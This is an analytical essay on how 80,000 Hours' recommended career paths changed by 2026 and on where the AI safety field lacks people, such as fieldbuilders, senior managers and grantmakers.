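The harm also depends on how many careers 80,000 Hours changes. In 2019 an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy questioned some of the people whose career changes the organisation valued most. When the analyst asked in more detail what they would have done otherwise, some gave 80,000 Hours much less credit than it had claimed. According to 80,000 Hours, the analyst estimated that it had overstated its impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. If the list influences fewer people than staff believed, it also pushes fewer into work that suits them badly. Researchers could test the critics'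 argument far better by asking people several years into a listed career equally detailed questions than by reading more forum threads.

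## How the list changed by 2026, and where people are needed

80,000 Hours has long worried that people misread its rankings. For *In which career can you make the most difference?* (2014), its staff rescored a list that included ordinary professions such as law, medicine and finance, and said they were still working out how to present it so that newcomers wouldn't misunderstand it.

The ten priority paths that 80,000 Hours was using by late 2018 were much more specialised. Its article *These are the world's highest impact career paths* lists AI policy and strategy first and AI safety technical research second, followed by grantmaking, jobs at effective altruist organisations, operations management, global priorities research, work on biological risks, expertise on China, earning to give through quantitative trading, and research on the psychology of decision-making. It also describes five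 broader categories, such as government and research, which staff thought would give almost every graduate at least one good option.

The article also tells readers to make their own shortlist much as staff make the ranking, by starting with pressing problems and finding the "key bottlenecks" on each, and then to focus on the careers that fit them best. So personal fit and bottlenecks were part of the advice from the start, but the article also named ten careers for readers to aim for.

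### Governance moves to the top

By April 2024, 80,000 Hours was listing AI safety technical research first in its site menu and AI governance second. That August it swapped them, and *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* gave nine reasons. Several concern what governance can achieve. For example, if researchers find ways to make AI safe, someone still has to ensure that companies use them. Good policy could also reduce both accidents and misuse of AI, and could give researchers more time.

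Other reasons concern how much an extra person could contribute. Governance jobs were increasing quickly, governments seemed readier to act, the field was less developed than technical research, and companies had begun to lobby against regulation. Staff also pointed out that many technically talented people were choosing governance because they thought they could make a bigger difference there. This is weaker evidence, since those people may have been relying on the same experts as 80,000 Hours.

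None of this changes how well anyone would do as a researcher. Staff still thought technical research would "easily be many people's best option" if it suited them, and they didn't estimate how far apart the two paths were. People much better suited to research therefore had little reason to change their plans because of the swap alone.

### A narrower focus and a ranked list

In March 2025 80,000 Hours announced on the EA Forum that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Staff thought companies could plausibly develop it by 2030, and that there was limited time to influence it before laws and norms were settled. They had ranked AI as the top problem since 2016, so that ranking did not change. But they now planned little or no research on careers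 unrelated to AI, and became more selective about listing such jobs on the job board. Older articles would stay online.

One commenter wanted 80,000 Hours to launch its AI work under a new name and keep the old organisation going, because newer projects couldn't quickly replace its 13 years of experience and the trust it had earned. A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still create one. But they also had to decide how to use their existing staff and site, and felt the site didn't convey how urgent they thought AI was. They accepted that they might lose some of their usual audience.

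Staff said that not everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI. But 80,000 Hours no longer plans to investigate what careers in global health achieve, so someone whose abilities suit that field needs a current estimate from elsewhere. The announcement refers people with other priorities to organisations such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers.

In September 2025, 80,000 Hours still ranked 11 paths by expected impact, "holding personal fit for each fixed", with AI governance first and technical research second. It listed another 11 in no particular order. Staff warned that the best jobs in a lower-ranked path would often be better than most jobs in a higher-ranked one. They also advised people early in their careers to build useful skills first, because most of the paths are hard to enter and people often spend years preparing. Choosing a broad set of skills might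 help these readers more than choosing a path.

### The bottleneck tags

By June 2026 80,000 Hours had dropped the ranking. Its page of top career paths listed 24 options, with advice to choose among them by personal fit at both the top and the bottom. Six had a "Key bottleneck" tag:

- AI safety fieldbuilding
- grantmaking
- pandemic prevention and biosecurity
- US electoral politics
- scaling organisations, which means running and expanding them
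- technical governance, which means using technical expertise to shape AI policy

AI safety technical research, AI policy research and AI policy jobs in the US government had no tag. Apart from a few guides marked as coming soon, the paths in each group were in alphabetical order, so a path's position did not indicate its impact.

The list changed a lot in nine months. In September 2025, grantmaking was seventh and operations tenth, and AI safety fieldbuilding and US electoral politics had no entries of their own.

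80,000 Hours had published most of the guides it had marked in June as coming soon by August 2026, including those on scaling organisations and technical governance. By November it had also added grantmaking for AI safety to its site menu. The menu still listed governance and technical research first among AI careers and had no bottleneck tags, so some visitors would see much the same order as before. 80,000 Hours doesn't seem to have explained the redesign publicly. None of the recent posts in its August blog index, or the posts under the team's name up to November, has a title about it.

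The new page is close to what one forum user proposed in 2022, an unordered list that prominently advised readers to choose by fit. There is no evidence that this proposal led to the redesign. The tags still create two tiers, and someone who wants approval can aim for a bottleneck as they might once have aimed for the top of the list. But a bottleneck tag is a claim about where more people are needed now, so it should go out of date if enough people move into that work.

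### Where people go

It is hard to tell how much any version of the list has affected people's careers. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reports that 59% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey said 80,000 Hours was important for getting them involved in effective altruism, a larger share than named anything else. But the question did not ask about choosing a job, and the answers cover the podcast and advising as well as the list. The survey also misses most people who looked at effective altruism and left.

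When the survey's respondents were asked the more relevant question of what had most influenced their ability to have a positive impact, 34% mentioned 80,000 Hours, and only personal connections came up more often. This fits the critics' view that the people around a reader matter more than the written advice, although a personal connection may also have provided a job lead or good advice about fit.

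The 80,000 Hours website had 6.6 million visits in 2024, but staff knew of only 142 people who had found a job or other placement through the job board that year. They think the true number could be up to three times as high.

Training figures show more directly where newcomers to AI safety are heading. In its guide to fieldbuilding, 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by the fieldbuilding organisations Kairos and Constellation that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, and only about 300 as other kinds of fellows. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) similarly expects 2,000–2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships that year. Zurek also guesses that several hundred finish governance and policy fellowships, which is hard to reconcile with only 300 non-research fellows unless some of them count as researchers. Training clearly favours research,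 but Zurek warns that the field uses "research" loosely, so the ratio of nearly seven to one may partly depend on definitions. The ratio also can't prove a shortage by itself, because the field may need many more researchers than organisers.

80,000 Hours also gives the example of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that runs a three-month policy fellowship. One round received thousands of applications, while a job helping to run the programme, open at the same time, drew only a few qualified candidates. This is one organisation's experience, and it compares all the applicants for the fellowship with only the qualified applicants for the job. A training programme should also attract more beginners than a job that requires experience.

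Employers' reports are better evidence of a shortage. According to 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, two recent surveys of AI safety organisations, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, found that the organisations struggled most to fill senior management and operations roles. Employers' interest in attracting more applicants doesn't explain this result, because it would apply equally if they were short of researchers.

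### Why some jobs are hard to fill

Fieldbuilding, management and grantmaking seem to be short of people for different reasons. Students who run university AI safety groups are the obvious candidates for fieldbuilding. Zurek reports that most of them want to become researchers, partly because they usually study computer science or something similar and technical jobs tend to pay better. 80,000 Hours agrees that the median technical job pays more, but says many fieldbuilding salaries are competitive.

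Research also has a clearer entry route than fieldbuilding. A student can take machine learning courses, read papers and apply to fellowships such as MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Fieldbuilding covers too many kinds of work to have a standard route, and few programmes teach it.

These reasons could explain most of the students' choices without status, but many people in the field think status matters too. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, which draws on a conversation with Ryan Kidd of MATS, says that people drawn to AI safety generally want to do research themselves, not manage it. Zurek thinks the field rewards researchers more than the people who lead its organisations, while most companies and governments do the opposite. These are impressions, and people could just as well prefer research because they enjoy it.

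A better test would be whether organisers still choose research when fieldbuilding offers similar pay and a clear way in. Zurek says more of them have begun to consider fieldbuilding since Kairos started working on the problem, which is a small hint that they might choose it under those conditions.

Status explains less of the shortage of senior managers. Zurek says that jobs for generalists often attract hundreds of applicants, but that almost none meet the employer's expectations. Organisations want people who have run a growing team and understand AI safety well, but they mostly find committed people with little experience, or experienced people who don't share the organisation's aims.

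80,000 Hours defends this high bar. Senior staff have to make decisions for organisations with unusual beliefs, for example that humanity could go extinct within ten years, and their colleagues have little time to teach them. The experienced people who could do these jobs also have careers and families, which leaves them less time for courses and conferences.

Some of the shortage may come from where employers look for candidates. Zurek wrote that there were almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside AI safety, apart from organisers in effective altruism. An astonished commenter pointed to the labour movement, religious movements and the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation with about four million members. Zurek had already clarified that such people exist but are hard to find because their job titles rarely mention fieldbuilding. Zurek had been in AI safety for only four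 months and relied heavily on posts from a few organisations, including MATS, so the review is a better guide to what employers say they need than to who could do the work.

### The shortage of grantmakers

The main argument for grantmaking is that money has grown faster than the number of people able to spend it well. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports that donors gave about $9 million to the field in 2017. In 2025, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) alone gave over $400 million, and plans to give over $1 billion in 2026. Zurek cites an estimate that there are only 30–60 AI safety grantmakers in the world.

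In a 2026 hiring appeal, Coefficient Giving estimated that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. If it hired one fewer person, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. The grantmaker therefore adds the benefit of spending the money sooner and choosing better projects, not the whole value of the grants. A year's delay does much more harm if transformative AI is close.

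According to the appeal, Coefficient Giving routinely hires fewer people than it planned to, and had extended the deadline because too few people had applied. One commenter blamed the employer's standards. A former Coefficient grantmaker had told the commenter that the job needed relatively senior people, perhaps with six or more years of experience. The commenter no longer encouraged friends to answer such appeals, because thousands of capable people might apply and all be rejected. They also named five organisations that they said could each use another $10 million, and asked why giving them the money required more staff.

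Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, replied that the team had hired several generalists straight from university, or during or soon after graduate school, and that they had done well. Another commenter pointed out that all of them had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Muehlhauser added that the team could take on only so many junior people without more managers. As for the five organisations, some groups might make good use of more money but still fall below the funder's bar, and others were waiting for someone to assess them. Most new staff time would go towards finding founders for projects that don't yet exist, which takes much longer than assessing applications.

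Both sides seem partly right. The extended deadline suggests more suitable people could have applied, but the high bar means most people who apply in response to the appeal will be rejected. Low status probably adds to the shortage. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that they got no "social credit" for much of the good they did. 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and that the guide's author used to work there, so the guide isn't independent evidence of the shortage, although staff say other major funders report the same limit.

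### When scarcity outweighs fit

80,000 Hours now recommends that even people well suited to research or policy consider fieldbuilding. Staff say they have seen many people leave promising careers in those areas and do more good as fieldbuilders. They also quote Asya Bergal, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, who thinks many recent hires at larger AI safety organisations could have more impact by founding or joining fieldbuilding projects.

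This advice can apply even to people who are better at research than at fieldbuilding. Suppose someone would be 1.5 times as productive as the average researcher, but only an average fieldbuilder. They should choose fieldbuilding if an extra average fieldbuilder adds more than 1.5 times as much as an extra average researcher. This resembles comparative advantage, except that the person is responding to a shortage across the whole field rather than to what one colleague could do.

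80,000 Hours uses BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, as evidence that the gap can be large. Nearly 1,000 of its former students now work full-time in the field. If BlueDot made each of them 10% more likely to do so, its seven staff have added the equivalent of about 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, but the staff would break even at only 0.7% if each former student does as much good as a BlueDot employee would have done in direct work. The calculation leaves out volunteers and future changes of career. BlueDot is also unusually successful, so a new fieldbuilder at a weaker organisation might add far less.

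The advantage could also shrink quickly. If a tenth of the 2,000 research fellows had trained for other roles instead, the number of other fellows would have risen from 300 to 500, and the number of researchers would have fallen by only 10%, so the advantage is a good reason for some fellows to switch, but not for most. Grantmaking has room for even fewer people, since 80,000 Hours thinks the field needs only dozens more grantmakers. A bottleneck tag on a popular website can therefore attract many more people than there are jobs, as the original priority paths did.

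People who are unsure whether to choose research or fieldbuilding may have reason to start with research. 80,000 Hours says it is generally easier to move from direct work into fieldbuilding than the reverse, and that fieldbuilding gives weaker career capital outside AI safety. But fieldbuilding offers fast promotion and a wide network within the field, and delaying it has a bigger downside for someone who expects transformative AI within a few years. Some researchers can also do both, for instance by teaching and supervising students.

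The kind of fieldbuilding also matters. Zurek finds that AI safety has plenty of junior researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them, which the missing tag on technical research doesn't show. Another programme for beginners could make supervisors harder to find. Zurek still thinks new training programmes would do a lot of good if they bring in experienced people or prepare newcomers for jobs organisations can't fill.
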